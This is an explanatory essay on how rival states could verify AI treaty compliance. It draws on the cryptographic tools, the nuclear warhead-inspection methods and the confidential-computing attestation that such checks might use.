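# Verifying the verifier in AI arms control

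## Why a verification system must itself be verified

In arms control, verification means checking whether the states that signed an agreement are keeping it. Nuclear arms control has relied on satellites, inspectors, seals and measuring instruments for this. Researchers are now trying to design an equivalent for artificial intelligence (AI), so that one state could establish, for example, that another had tested a dangerous model before releasing it. Most of the proposals use computers to do the checking, which creates a second problem, because either state could rig those computers, or the programs on them, against the other. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, July 2025) gives the fullest account of both problems.

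News coverage of the US-China talks and of AI arms control up to December 2026 reports no AI agreement with verification of this kind. Besides a bilateral dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, the nearest thing is a November 2026 understanding between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI. It appears in no written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

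The literature borrows the terms Prover and Verifier from cryptography. The Prover is the party that wants to show its computing complies, and the Verifier is the party that examines it. In a reciprocal agreement, each state is the Prover for its own data centers and the Verifier for its rival's. This restrains their demands somewhat, because a state that asks for wide access as Verifier has to grant its rival the same access.

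### Checking a computation means touching the secret

A Prover has to reveal information to be believed, and that information may weaken its security. This conflict is called the transparency-security tradeoff. Harack and colleagues cite Saddam Hussein, who kept obstructing United Nations weapons inspectors because he was concerned that they would expose his regime's security apparatus to foreign attack. The severity of the tradeoff depends on how sensitive the information is, how much the inspection reveals beyond compliance, and what the rival's intelligence services already know. A procedure that revealed only that the Prover was complying might avoid the tradeoff entirely.

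Missile counting comes fairly close to that. A missile launcher is a physical object at a location, satellites can do part of the counting without anyone's permission, and an inspector can count launchers without learning how the guidance system works. A computation can't be seen and counted in this way. Harack and colleagues note that even detailed power readings from inside a data center do not yet let an outsider reliably tell what kind of work the chips are doing. The evidence about a model is in its own files: the weights (the numbers that training produces and that fix the model's behavior), the training data and the code. A state would also most want to protect these files, because anyone who copies the weights has the model.

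Somebody or something must therefore examine the secret itself. Human inspectors are poorly suited to this because nobody can wipe their memories afterwards and they cannot read files that run from gigabytes to petabytes. A program can do better on both counts. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, observes that programmers can write code that keeps and transmits nothing beyond the agreed result, and that all parties can inspect such code down to the byte. But a Verifier is unlikely to accept a test that the Prover alone has written. At least part of the program, or of the data it uses, must come from the Verifier, so the Verifier's code ends up running on the Prover's secrets.

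*Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments* (Trager, 2025) distinguishes two easily confused meanings of "verification". Computer scientists usually mean testing a system they control to find out whether they built it correctly. In international agreements, someone else controls the system and is trying to signal that it has certain properties. Both states are in the second situation when they share a checking machine. Neither can take the machine home and test it in private, because the other would then suspect tampering.

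### A test of weapons knowledge

One case will serve throughout. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe a possible rule under which developers would have to test frontier models for how far they increase access to weapons of mass destruction, and deal with any unmanageable risk before large-scale deployment. Suppose, more simply, that a treaty forbids deploying any model that scores above a threshold on a test of weapons knowledge. State A has trained a model and holds the weights. State B holds a set of secret questions and the code that scores the answers. Weights, questions and code go into a computer, the model answers, and the only agreed output is "pass" or "fail". (Whether such a threshold captures the real danger is a separate matter, as Baker and colleagues say of technical rules in general.)

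Harack gives two reasons for B to keep the questions secret. Questions that test a model's knowledge of biological weapons may contain dangerous information. Also, if A knew the questions, it could train the model to fail only those and leave the rest of the model's knowledge intact.

Harack reports that the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have already demonstrated a milder version of this arrangement, in which the parties inspected code together and then ran it on private data from more than one organization. The demonstration depended on hardware that supports secret computation, such as confidential computing, which shields code and data even from the machine's operator. Harack thinks this is probably good enough for commercial models, but he would not count on it to protect state secrets if the United States or China tried hard to break it.

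With a hostile and competent rival on the other side, A has to settle these questions before it lets its weights near the machine:

- Is the code that runs the code that A reviewed? B could submit a harmless program for review and load a different one on the day.
- Does anything except the verdict leave? A program can smuggle out fragments of the weights in places where nobody looks for data, such as the exact timing of its output or the length of a log file.
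- Do the hidden questions serve their declared purpose? Harack and colleagues imagine a Verifier whose secret test content finds out whether the Prover's model recognizes a particular camouflage pattern, which would expose a weakness in the Prover's military.

B has doubts of its own:

- Does the verdict come from the real model? A could bring a weaker one to the test and deploy the stronger.
- Does it come from unaltered code? If A has a way into the machine, it can change one line so that the output is always "pass".

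Restricting the verdict to pass or fail helps A less than one might expect. Such a verdict carries at most one bit of information, but one bit is enough to answer the camouflage question. If B may repeat the test with new questions, twenty runs could in principle single out one possibility among about a million. A can refuse a test that it distrusts, and Harack and colleagues assume that the Prover always keeps this right. But if the test was harmless, other states may take the refusal as a sign of guilt.

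### Hashes, commitments, keys and signatures

Some of these doubts are about identity, such as whether this is the same code, the same model or the same set of questions. Cryptography handles such doubts well, and nearly every proposal uses the same few cryptographic tools.

A hash function is a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used standard, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters, whether the input is one word or the complete weights of a model. The same file always gives the same string. Changing one character gives a string with no visible relation to the first, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. If A records the hash of the code it reviewed, it can later compare that hash with the hash of the code on the machine, but it still has to trust whatever reports the second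 hash.

A cryptographic commitment lets a party fix a piece of data now and reveal it later, or never. The party adds a random number to the data, hashes the two together and hands over the hash. Without the random number, a rival could hash every likely guess and see which one matched.

In a toy version that can be worked out on paper, B's test has four questions, each with answers numbered 1 to 4, and the answer key is 3142. A worries that B will change the key once the model's answers are in. B picks a random four-digit number, 5879, writes it after the key to get 31425879, divides by 9973 and keeps the remainder, 956. B gives A this remainder, which commits B to the key. After the test, B opens the commitment by disclosing 3142 and 5879. A repeats the division, gets 956 and accepts the key. If B had claimed that the key was 3143, with the same random number, A would have found a remainder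 of 983 and known that B was cheating.

Before the opening, A can learn practically nothing about the key from the remainder 956, because each of the 256 possible keys gives that remainder when paired with some four-digit number. But B can cheat in this toy version, because anyone can run the division backwards to find another matching pair. For example, B could claim the key 3143 with the random number 5852, which also gives 956. A real commitment uses SHA-256 instead of division and a much longer random number, and no known method would let B find a second matching pair in any feasible time.

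In the treaty case, the parties can open the commitment inside the checking computer, so that the data stay secret. Harack sketches a scheme in which hardware in the Prover's data center produces commitments while the original computation runs. Later, in a secure facility that both sides oversee, the parties use these commitments to check whether the Prover has supplied the true data. The hardware matters because a commitment fixes data without making them true, so A could commit to the wrong model. Harack and colleagues give the same warning about sealed declarations of, say, the locations of sensitive sites. Such a declaration may be a lie if nobody ever opens any part of it, and the part opened should preferably be chosen at random or by the rival.

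Keys and signatures help identify who produced a message. A computer generates two mathematically linked keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Anybody can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can read it. To create a digital signature, the owner combines the hash of a document with the private key. Anybody can then use the public key to confirm that the signature fits that document.

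In RSA, one of the oldest such schemes, a toy public key is the pair of numbers 33 and 3, and the matching private key is 7. To sign a document whose hash is 4, the owner raises 4 to the 7th power, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. A reader cubes 16 to get 4,096, divides by 33, and accepts the signature because the remainder, 4, matches the hash. The reader never learns the 7. A forger could work out the 7 by splitting 33 into 3 times 11, but real keys use numbers of 600 digits or more, which nobody can split with present computers.

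The checking machine in the example would hold a private key and use it to sign the verdict together with the hashes of the code, the weights and the questions. Nobody could then change "fail" to "pass" in transit or attach an old verdict to a new model. The signature assures B that the verdict was signed with that key, but if A has extracted the key from the chip, A could have signed the verdict itself.

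### The regress

Each of these tools replaces a large doubt with a smaller one about whatever the tool relies on. B trusts the verdict because it is signed, trusts the signature because the key is locked in a chip, and trusts the chip because someone inspected it with an instrument. That instrument also came from a factory and runs software. Harack and colleagues point out that a claim from a digital system is usually only as credible as every layer beneath it, down to the hardware supply chain.

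The same thing happens with B's hidden questions. A wants to check them, but B must then ask whether A's check will leak the questions, and wants to examine the check. Whoever examines it needs a tool, which the other side has reason to doubt. If the only reason to trust one check is another check that a possibly dishonest party built, the same question arises again, without end. Harack and colleagues call this the "Who watches the watchers?" problem. They say a robust answer is beyond the scope of their work, and offer partial remedies that range from neutral assessors to public tests of private tests.

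To end the regress, the chain of checks has to reach something a party can confirm without taking anyone's word for it. A state can check some cryptographic proofs on its own computer, which Harack and colleagues point out is then the only computer it has to trust. Where no such proof is practical, designers can make each further deception harder. The regress stays open in principle, but a cheat has to defeat one more check at every step.

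Harack and colleagues illustrate the second approach with two imperfect checks. If a cheat has a 20 percent chance of getting past one and a 5 percent chance of getting past the other, and the two are independent, the cheat has a 1 percent chance of getting past both (0.20 × 0.05). Suppose the cheat gains G if nobody notices and loses L if somebody does. With a chance p of escaping notice, the cheat comes out ahead on average only if G is more than (1 − p)/p times L. That means G must be more than 19 times L against the 5 percent check alone, and more than 99 times L against both checks.

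This reasoning depends almost entirely on the two checks being independent. If both run on the same make of chip, and one hidden flaw in it defeats them together, the chance of escape can be as high as 5 percent and the second check has added nothing. The reasoning also serves B better than A, because a later check may still catch a state that has deployed a forbidden model and has to keep hiding it, whereas a state that has stolen a set of weights keeps them even if the theft is discovered the next day. A therefore has good reason to want something closer to an end to the regress to protect its secrets, while B can more easily accept rising costs.

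Governments must decide how much certainty is enough, and one that insists on ruling out every conceivable trick will probably sign nothing. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, puts avoiding worst-case thinking first among the lessons that nuclear verification holds for AI. Harack and colleagues sound stricter when they advise treating any system as vulnerable until it has survived years or decades of extreme scrutiny, but they too accept that no agreement in history has been perfectly verifiable. They judge that the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 came fairly close, after years of negotiation and with a tight focus on one kind of activity.

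## How nuclear arms control made inspection equipment acceptable to both sides

The same conflict arose decades ago over bans on nuclear testing. To detect forbidden underground explosions, each superpower wanted seismic sensors on the other's territory, where it could not guard them. In the nuclear literature, the inspected state is the host (the Prover) and the state checking it is the inspector (the Verifier). The inspector needed to know that the readings came unaltered from its sensor. The host wanted to read every message before it left the country, because foreign electronics near a military site could transmit much more than seismic data. Ordinary encryption would have protected the readings but hidden them from the host.

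Protecting the sensors themselves was fairly easy. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's security engineering textbook, describes a design in which the seismometers sit in a steel tube at the bottom of a drill hole filled with concrete. Anyone who digs toward them shakes them, so they detect the tampering.

The messages were harder to protect. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons lab, worked on a method called authentication without secrecy, which he summarized in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (1985). Suppose each reading is a 48-bit number. The sensor adds 16 zeros and encrypts all 64 bits with a secret key. The host and the inspector both hold a second key, which can decrypt messages but cannot create them. The host decrypts each message before passing it on and sees that it contains only the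 reading and the zeros. The inspector decrypts the same message and accepts it only if the zeros are there. To pass off a false reading, the host would have to guess a 64-bit message that decrypts to something ending in 16 zeros, and each guess has a 1 in 65,536 chance of succeeding. With an older kind of cipher, the same key encrypts and decrypts, so a host that had the key could forge messages. The host would therefore get the key only after passing the message on.

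### Ten hidden bits in a missile field

Simmons found the flaw in such schemes through a plan for hiding missiles. In *The history of subliminal channels* (1998), Simmons recalled that in 1978 the United States was considering a way to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Anderson puts the number of missiles at 100. Giant trucks would move them around at random, so a surprise attack would have to destroy all 1,000 silos to be sure of hitting every missile. A Soviet sensor package in each silo would detect whether a missile was present, sign this single bit and send it to Moscow through an American monitoring station. If the sensors detected missiles in more than 100 silos, the Soviet Union would know that the United States was cheating.

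The plan worked only if Moscow could not tell which silo a message came from. Simmons realized that the signature had room for ten bits, which can take 1,024 values and so could identify one silo among 1,000.

In the simplest version, the sensor has two secret keys instead of one. Each key encrypts the same reading into a different message, but the host's key decrypts both correctly, so the host sees nothing wrong. The inspector encrypts the reading again with both keys to find out which one the sensor used, and so learns one extra bit. Simmons called this a subliminal channel because the host can read the message without noticing the channel.

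Many signature methods leave far more room to hide information because they mix a fresh random number into each signature. The signer can then choose among an enormous number of valid signatures for the same message. *Nuclear Command and Control* describes a crude way to exploit this. The sensor tries random numbers until ten agreed positions in the signature give the silo's number, which takes about a thousand attempts on average.

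Simmons found a more efficient way for a signature method invented by Taher ElGamal, and small numbers are enough to follow it. The public numbers are 23 and 5. The sensor and Moscow share the private number 3. The host receives the number 10, which is the remainder when 5³ is divided by 23, and uses it to check signatures. The sensor wants to sign the message 8 and secretly send the number 7:

- An honest sensor would pick a random number at this point. The cheating sensor uses 7 instead. It raises 5 to the 7th power, divides by 23 and keeps the remainder, 17, as the first half of the signature.
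- For the second half it looks for a number y such that 3 × 17 + 7 × y leaves the remainder 8 when divided by 22. The answer is 19.
- The host checks the signature (17, 19) by multiplying 10¹⁷ by 17¹⁹ and dividing by 23. The remainder is 16, the same as for 5⁸, so the signature is valid.
- Moscow knows the private number 3, so it can look for the number h such that 3 × 17 + 19 × h leaves the remainder 8 when divided by 22. The answer is 7, the hidden number.

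The host could find the 7 by trial and error with numbers this small, but not with the much larger ones used in practice. *Subliminal Channels in the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA)* (1993) describes that algorithm, which the US government adopted as a standard in the 1990s, as the most hospitable setting for such channels found until then. By 1998, Simmons put the potential capacity of these channels in the most popular signature methods at a couple of hundred bits per signature.

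Anderson's remedy is a signature method without a random ingredient, such as RSA. In the earlier toy RSA example, the hash 4 has only one valid signature, 16, so the signer can't choose between signatures. The machine that signs the verdict on an AI model needs the same precaution, because otherwise its signature could leak most of an encryption key even when the verdict is just the word "pass".

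The United States never used the silo plan. According to ScienceBlogs' *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), Simmons attributed this to cost rather than the flaw, which the National Security Agency thought would have been easy to prevent in practice. The blog also reports a reader's doubts about the story's treaty background and suggests that Simmons may have confused the Minuteman with another missile, though the mathematics doesn't depend on these details.

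Signatures raised another difficulty, because a state could disown an embarrassing message by claiming that the official in charge of the signing key had defected and forged it. Anderson reports that the keys therefore had to be generated inside the package after both sides had sealed it. In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988), Simmons linked two or more authentication channels, each contributed by a different party, so that each party had to trust only its own part. Everybody could read the data, and a forgery would have required all the parties to conspire. Simmons called this a complete technical solution, but he assumed that a suitable data acquisition system existed and considered only tampering with the data. He left open how the parties could come to trust the instrument itself.

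### Who holds the instrument last

*Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) divides trust in the instrument into two tasks. In equipment authentication, the inspector gains confidence that a measuring system works as expected and that nobody has tampered with it. (In ordinary computer security, "authentication" usually means checking who a user is.) In equipment certification, the host has to satisfy itself that the system is safe to use near a nuclear weapon and does not store or transmit secrets.

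These two tasks conflict. The host can't certify a device without examining it closely, perhaps with no inspector in the room, which gives the host an ideal opportunity to alter it. Under New START, the US-Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, the inspecting state had to send its equipment 30 days before an inspection. The host could then spend eight hours examining and partly dismantling it, although with an inspector present, and kept it in its own storage between uses. The inspector's checks before shipping therefore gave much less assurance by the time of the inspection.

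Reversing the order doesn't solve the problem, because whichever side is last alone with the device can undo the other's assurance. If the inspector gets the device back for a final check before the measurement, the inspector could add a transmitter that the host's examination would have found. If the inspector gets it back after the measurement, the inspector could search its memory for information about the warhead.

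New START avoided most of this trouble by measuring very little. Its inspectors used simple neutron counters, mainly to confirm that an object was not nuclear. They authenticated a counter by holding a known radioactive source next to it and watching the count rise, but did little to check its built-in computer's software for tampering. This test cannot detect a counter that gives correct readings with the test source but false ones during the inspection.

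Vavrek and colleagues built an attack of that kind. The host knows when the measurement will take place and alters a common software library that the measuring program relies on. During the inspection, the altered library counts a random 10 percent of the gamma rays twice, so a warhead missing 10 percent of its fissile material gives 99 percent of the normal reading (0.9 × 1.1). A host that repeated this with many warheads could build up a secret stockpile. The hash of the measuring program would still be correct, because the program itself has not changed.

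One defense against tampering is to take a kind of fingerprint of the whole instrument. Before handing the instrument over, the inspector runs it through a secret sequence of random settings, which can include the voltage, the measuring time and the date on the clock, and records the output. The inspector repeats the sequence after the inspection. Because radioactive decay is random, the two sets of readings never match exactly. The inspector therefore squares the difference between the two counts at each energy level, divides by the sum of the two counts, and averages the results. An average near 1 means that the instrument has probably not changed, and a much larger one triggers an alarm.

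In a demonstration with a gamma-ray detector, this method caught both types of tampering that Vavrek and colleagues tried, but they still describe authentication as an open problem in arms control. The method also requires the host to return the device, which a host may well refuse to do once the device has measured a real warhead.

### From the detector to the light

A detailed measurement of a warhead would reveal part of its design, so the inspector can't be allowed to see the measurement. New START used a simple method to count the warheads on a missile. As Baker explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), the host opened the front of the missile but put a soft cover over the contents, so that inspectors could count the objects underneath without learning their technical characteristics. An information barrier similarly protects a measurement by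 recording the secret data inside a closed device and showing only the agreed result.

One type of barrier checks whether a container holds weapons-grade plutonium. A detector turns gamma rays from the container into electrical pulses, whose heights depend on the energies of the rays. A circuit sorts the pulses by height to build a spectrum, in which each isotope produces peaks at known energies. A small computer finds the peaks of plutonium-239 and plutonium-240, calculates the ratio of the two isotopes and compares it with the limit in the agreement. It then turns on a green light for a pass or a red light for a fail. An expert could learn a good deal about the warhead from the spectrum, but the spectrum never leaves the shielded box, which has no permanent memory to store it.

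The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, worked on barriers of this type in the Trilateral Initiative from 1996 to 2002. They chose to measure attributes, properties that any genuine warhead component of a given type should have, such as the presence of plutonium, its isotopic ratio and a minimum mass. Russian and American scientists later built a prototype and demonstrated it on plutonium samples in the Russian weapons city of Sarov in 2009.

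British and Norwegian scientists began working together in 2007 and jointly designed an information barrier, so that neither side had to accept a finished device from the other. Norway has no nuclear weapons, and Britain was not allowed to teach it anything about building them. In a 2009 rehearsal, the partners therefore used radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium, and Norway played the nuclear-armed state.

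An attribute can be sensitive because it has to describe real warheads. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) raises this objection and pursues the alternative of comparing each warhead with a template. The template is a warhead that both sides accept as genuine, for instance because the inspector picked it at random from deployed missiles. Neither side then has to state what a warhead contains. But if the host plants a fake template, every fake that matches it will pass.

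Both methods still depend on the barrier itself. According to *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026), a digital barrier is likely to contain chips with millions of components about 50 nanometers in size, far too small for X-ray imaging to resolve. Nobody can currently prove by inspection that such a chip has no undeclared circuits.

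One response is to use old chips. In 2019, Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser built a prototype inspection system around the 6502, a 1975 processor used in early home computers such as the Apple II. It has only about 3,500 transistors, and its features are roughly 8 micrometers across, 160 times the size of the 50-nanometer components that Kowitt and colleagues mention. Its age also helps, because engineers in 1975 had no reason to hide a back door for use in a warhead inspection decades later, and an inspector can buy old specimens from sources that the host does not control. Kowitt and colleagues object that such a system still runs stored software, which somebody has to authenticate.

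Their own device therefore has no software at all. It consists of about 500 ordinary components such as resistors, capacitors and single transistors, each large enough to X-ray or cut open. To find out whether an object contains enough uranium-235, the device exploits the fact that this isotope strongly absorbs neutrons with an energy of 8.8 electronvolts:

- A generator fires a short burst of neutrons at the object, and the fast ones reach the detector on the far side before the slow ones. Those with an energy of 8.8 electronvolts arrive after about 56 microseconds.
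- The burst also starts a capacitor charging at a steady rate, so that its voltage serves as a clock. Two circuits watch the voltage and mark the beginning and end of an agreed window, from 54 to 58 microseconds.
- An amplifier passes on the detector's pulses only during this window and sends all the others to ground. The unfiltered signal exists only in the 15 components of this amplifier.
- Another circuit discards pulses of the wrong height, most of which come from gamma rays. A row of small lights shows the number of remaining pulses in binary.
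- The inspector repeats the count for a window from 95 to 105 microseconds, where the uranium isotopes in the test have no such absorption, and divides the first count rate by the second. More uranium-235 gives a lower ratio.

Highly enriched uranium, which stood in for a genuine warhead component, gave a ratio of 0.372. Depleted uranium, which stood in for a fake, gave 0.482. The difference is six times its statistical uncertainty. With this device, the inspector sees a few counts instead of a green or red light, and the verdict comes from a statistical test that the two states agreed on beforehand.

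The experiment used thin plates of uranium, which are much simpler than a warhead, and the main result comes from the two days when the neutron generator ran steadily. Kowitt and colleagues also do not resolve how to authenticate everything around the circuit, including the detector, the cables and the power supply. They point out that no state has yet tried to confirm the dismantling of another's warheads under an arms control agreement. All these barriers are still prototypes, and no hostile intelligence service has had a strong reason to attack one in use.

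### Random selection

Even a device with only 500 simple components needs checking, and the most thorough checks destroy it. One side therefore supplies several identical copies, and the other chooses at random which to use and which to take apart. The supplier has to deliver the copies before it knows which will be taken apart, so it can't arrange for only the untampered ones to be inspected.

If the host supplies the devices, it need not worry much about certification, because it built them and they never leave its territory. The inspector gets its assurance from the random choice of copies, as long as the host is never alone with the chosen ones afterwards. Kowitt and colleagues describe a version with the roles reversed, in which the inspector supplies n copies, the host destroys all but two in testing, and the remaining two serve interchangeably in the inspection. They put the chance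 that a malicious substitution goes undetected at 2/[n(n − 1)], which is the chance of leaving one particular pair out of all the possible pairs. That is 1 in 45 for ten copies and 1 in 190 for twenty.

This formula applies to cheating that requires altering both surviving devices, for example because a single altered one would give different readings from its partner. A device that measures correctly but also stores secrets would give the same readings as its partner. If only one of the n copies is altered this way, its chance of surviving the selection is 2/n, which is 1 in 5 for ten copies and 1 in 10 for twenty. The host can reduce this risk by keeping or destroying the surviving devices after the inspection.

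Random selection also works only if whoever takes a device apart can tell whether it has been altered. This is realistic for a circuit of large components but not for a modern processor, so sampling processors helps only to the extent that the examination of each chip can be trusted.

### Comparing warheads without recording the secret

An information barrier temporarily holds secret data, so the host has to trust that the equipment erases it. Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to avoid this in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). They borrowed the idea from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Under their protocol, an honest host reveals only whether the inspected object is a genuine warhead.

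The inspector sends neutrons through the template and through the warhead under test, with an array of detectors behind each. A plain recording would be an image of the warhead's interior, so the host secretly preloads the detectors with a negative of that image. Suppose a detector would count 5,000 neutrons with nothing in the way, and the template lets 3,200 of them through to one detector. The host preloads that detector with 1,800 counts, which brings its total after the measurement to about 5,000. Every other detector also ends at about 5,000, so the inspector sees only random noise around that number. If the warhead is a fake that lets 3,600 neutrons through at the same spot, the detector shows 5,400. The excess of 400 is far larger than the random variation of about 71 counts (the square root of 5,000), so the inspector can detect the fake.

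The host might try to load one set of detectors to match the template and another to match the fake, so the inspector decides at random which set goes behind which object. A cheating host then has a 1 in 2 chance of being caught in each round and a 1 in 32 chance of getting through five rounds.

*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) reports an experiment on this principle that used arrangements of metal cubes instead of warheads. The detectors contained no electronics. They held tiny droplets of superheated liquid that turned into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them, and the bubbles served as the record. The experiment confirmed that the method could tell whether two objects were the same without revealing their shape or composition.

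The guarantee holds only if the host is honest and makes no mistakes. If the host sets a genuine warhead down at a slightly wrong angle, the negative no longer fits and part of the outline becomes visible. The method still needs a genuine template.

Kowitt and colleagues combine a related idea with their circuit. The host places an enriched uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam and leaves it there for both the template and the warhead, so the inspector can compare the two counts but can't work out how much of the absorption is due to the warhead. Even if the circuit let more information through than agreed, the foil would protect the design.

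### From warheads to models

Baker concludes from the nuclear record that states could manage the main foreseeable difficulties of verifying rules on large-scale AI training if they prepare. The strongest verification systems in nuclear arms control have had no known major failures. States have also gradually come to accept inspectors close to sensitive missiles and centrifuges. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, allowed inspections for intermediate-range missiles before the more important long-range ones. This suggests starting with AI models that matter less to national security.

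But one of Baker's conditions is that somebody first develops secure, affordable, privacy-preserving ways to inspect AI hardware, and this is most of the difficulty. The good record of nuclear verification comes from counting missiles, tracking uranium and plutonium, and detecting explosions. It is weak evidence of whether two rivals would trust a machine that handles their most valuable secrets, since no treaty has yet relied on an information barrier to identify a warhead.

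The procedures carry over fairly well to AI. The owners of a data center and its inspectors can design a checking computer together, select it at random from several copies, generate its keys after sealing it, and make sure that neither side is ever alone with it. Some steps, such as comparison, are even easier with AI, because inspectors can check whether two files match by comparing their hashes. Comparing warheads takes physics and statistics, since even two of the same type are never exactly alike.

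Hardware this simple is too slow to run a large language model. A 6502 performs perhaps 10,000 multiplications per second. A language model with 100 billion weights needs at least 100 billion multiplications to produce a single word, which would take a 6502 about four months. The processor could still do small jobs outside the model, such as comparing two hashes or turning on the light. The model itself has to run on modern chips with billions of transistors, and its weights pass through a large part of them, whereas only 15 components in the neutron circuit hold the unfiltered signal.

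A warhead measurement is also fixed. Uranium-235 will always absorb neutrons of 8.8 electronvolts, so two states can spend years agreeing on one window and then use it indefinitely. Kowitt and colleagues accept that their device needs physical changes before it can measure anything else, in exchange for making it easy to inspect. A test of weapons knowledge has to be revised because models gain new abilities, questions leak, and developers change the software that runs the models. Both sides must then check each revision. Under New START, the host had 30 days and an eight-hour examination to approve a simple neutron counter. At that pace, an AI test could be out of date before both sides had accepted it.

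Finally, almost all the secrets in a warhead inspection belong to the inspected state. The inspector may keep its random choices secret for a while, but both states know exactly what the instrument measures and what counts as a pass. In the treaty test described earlier, state B also needs to hide its questions. An information barrier for AI would have to protect the model from B and the questions from A, while still giving A some assurance about what B is asking.

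## Confirming that the reviewed code is the code that runs

Cloud companies already rent out machines that do part of what states A and B need. Their customers worry that the company could read their data, or run a different program from the one they asked for and send back false results. Chips with confidential computing address both worries. They run the program in an enclave, a protected area whose memory they encrypt, and they sign a statement of which code the enclave has loaded, which is called remote attestation. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how two parties that distrust each other can share one enclave. Both approve the program beforehand, and both check the signed statement before either hands over any data.

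Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose using such enclaves to test another country's models. Like Harack, they doubt that existing AI chips would withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. The protection also fails if the chip's manufacturer colludes with whoever runs the machine. The steps below assume that the chip works as specified and that nobody has extracted its secret key.

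### From source code to verdict

In the test of weapons knowledge, suppose that B lets A read the scoring code from the start, so that B's only secrets are the questions and the answer key. The full sequence would be:

1. Programmers from both states read the source code of everything that will run in the enclave, including the operating system and the software libraries.
2. Each state compiles the source into machine code in its own laboratory and hashes the result. The two hashes must be identical.
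3. The machine starts. Each layer of software hashes the next one before handing control to it, and the chip keeps a running record of these hashes, called a measurement.
4. A and B each send the machine a fresh random number. The program in the enclave generates a new pair of keys. The chip then signs a report containing the measurement, both random numbers and the new public key.
5. On its own computers, each state checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, looks for its own random number, and compares the measurement with the value it expects from step 2.
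6. If everything matches, A uses the enclave's public key to send it the key to the encrypted weights, and B does the same for the encrypted questions.
7. The program decrypts both files inside the enclave, hashes them, puts the questions to the model and scores the answers. It releases "pass" or "fail", signed together with the hashes.
8. The program stops, and the chip destroys the temporary key that encrypted the enclave's memory. Anything left in the memory chips is then unreadable.

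The machine holds no secrets before step 6, so if the hashes differ, the two states have lost only time. One of the states has to start the machine. According to Trask and colleagues, the only privilege this gives that state is the ability to switch the machine off.

The running record in step 3 prevents A from hiding a tampered layer. In a toy version, the record starts at 0. For each new layer, the chip multiplies the record by 10, adds the layer's hash, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder. If the firmware, the operating system and the checking program have the hashes 41, 27 and 63, the record goes from 41 to 49 to 68. If A alters the operating system and its hash becomes 28, the record goes from 41 to 50 to 78, and B sees the wrong value. The altered system can't undo this, because the firmware recorded its hash before starting it, and software can add to the record but never reset it.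 A could find a program whose hash brings the record back to 68, but only because the numbers in this example are so small.

The random numbers in step 4 prevent A from presenting an old report, made before the machine was modified. The new public key prevents A from forwarding a valid report from an unmodified machine while B is communicating with a modified one. B encrypts its key with the public key in the report, and only the enclave that produced the report can decrypt B's key.

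B learns from step 7 which weights the machine tested, but not which weights A will deploy. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) extends the sequence to deployment. The deployed model also runs in an enclave, which hashes the loaded weights and starts only if they are the audited ones. With each answer, the user receives signed evidence that links the answer to the model and its test result. B would therefore notice if A swapped the model in a service that uses these enclaves, but not if A ran a stronger model elsewhere.

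### What a matching hash proves

A matching hash proves that the program is the one A reviewed, but not that it is harmless. If B has hidden a leak in the source and A's reviewers have missed it, every check in the sequence succeeds and the chip certifies the leaking program.

The measurement also describes the software only as it was loaded. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave that allows remote logins, which would let an administrator change the code after the chip has signed the report. The enclave therefore needs an operating system without remote login, keyboard or screen, and with strict limits on outgoing messages. Each data file also comes from a party with a motive to cheat. A weights file with a deliberately malformed header, for example, could exploit a bug in the program that reads it and take control of the enclave. Schnabl and colleagues therefore run both the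 model and the test code in a sandbox, an inner compartment that isolates them from the software that measures and signs.

Reviewers can also read a program without understanding it. The Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers compete to write innocent-looking code that misbehaves, tested this in 2015 with a problem from arms control. The organizers and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, asked for a short function that compares a warhead's radiation with a reference and secretly lets a cheating host pass. In Linus Åkesson's winning entry, each file looked correct by itself, but one stored numbers in 64 bits and another read them as 32-bit numbers, because the same type name meant different things in the two files.

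Harack and colleagues suggest two ways to make the review more thorough. Technical teams from the rival states could develop the software together, as American and Soviet teams did for nuclear verification, or the states could publish the code and pay a bounty to anyone who finds a serious flaw. They think open development could lead to more adversarial testing than even a great power could manage alone.

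### Getting the same hash twice

Two people who compile the same source code usually get different files. The compiler may insert the date or the folder's name, or combine the files in whatever order the disk returned them, so the hashes differ. Step 2 therefore requires a reproducible build, in which everyone who follows the same instructions gets exactly the same file. The developers set the date to an agreed value, sort the files, and specify the exact version of every tool. This is tedious but well understood. Debian, a large free operating system, has made more than 90 percent of its tens of thousands of software packages reproducible.

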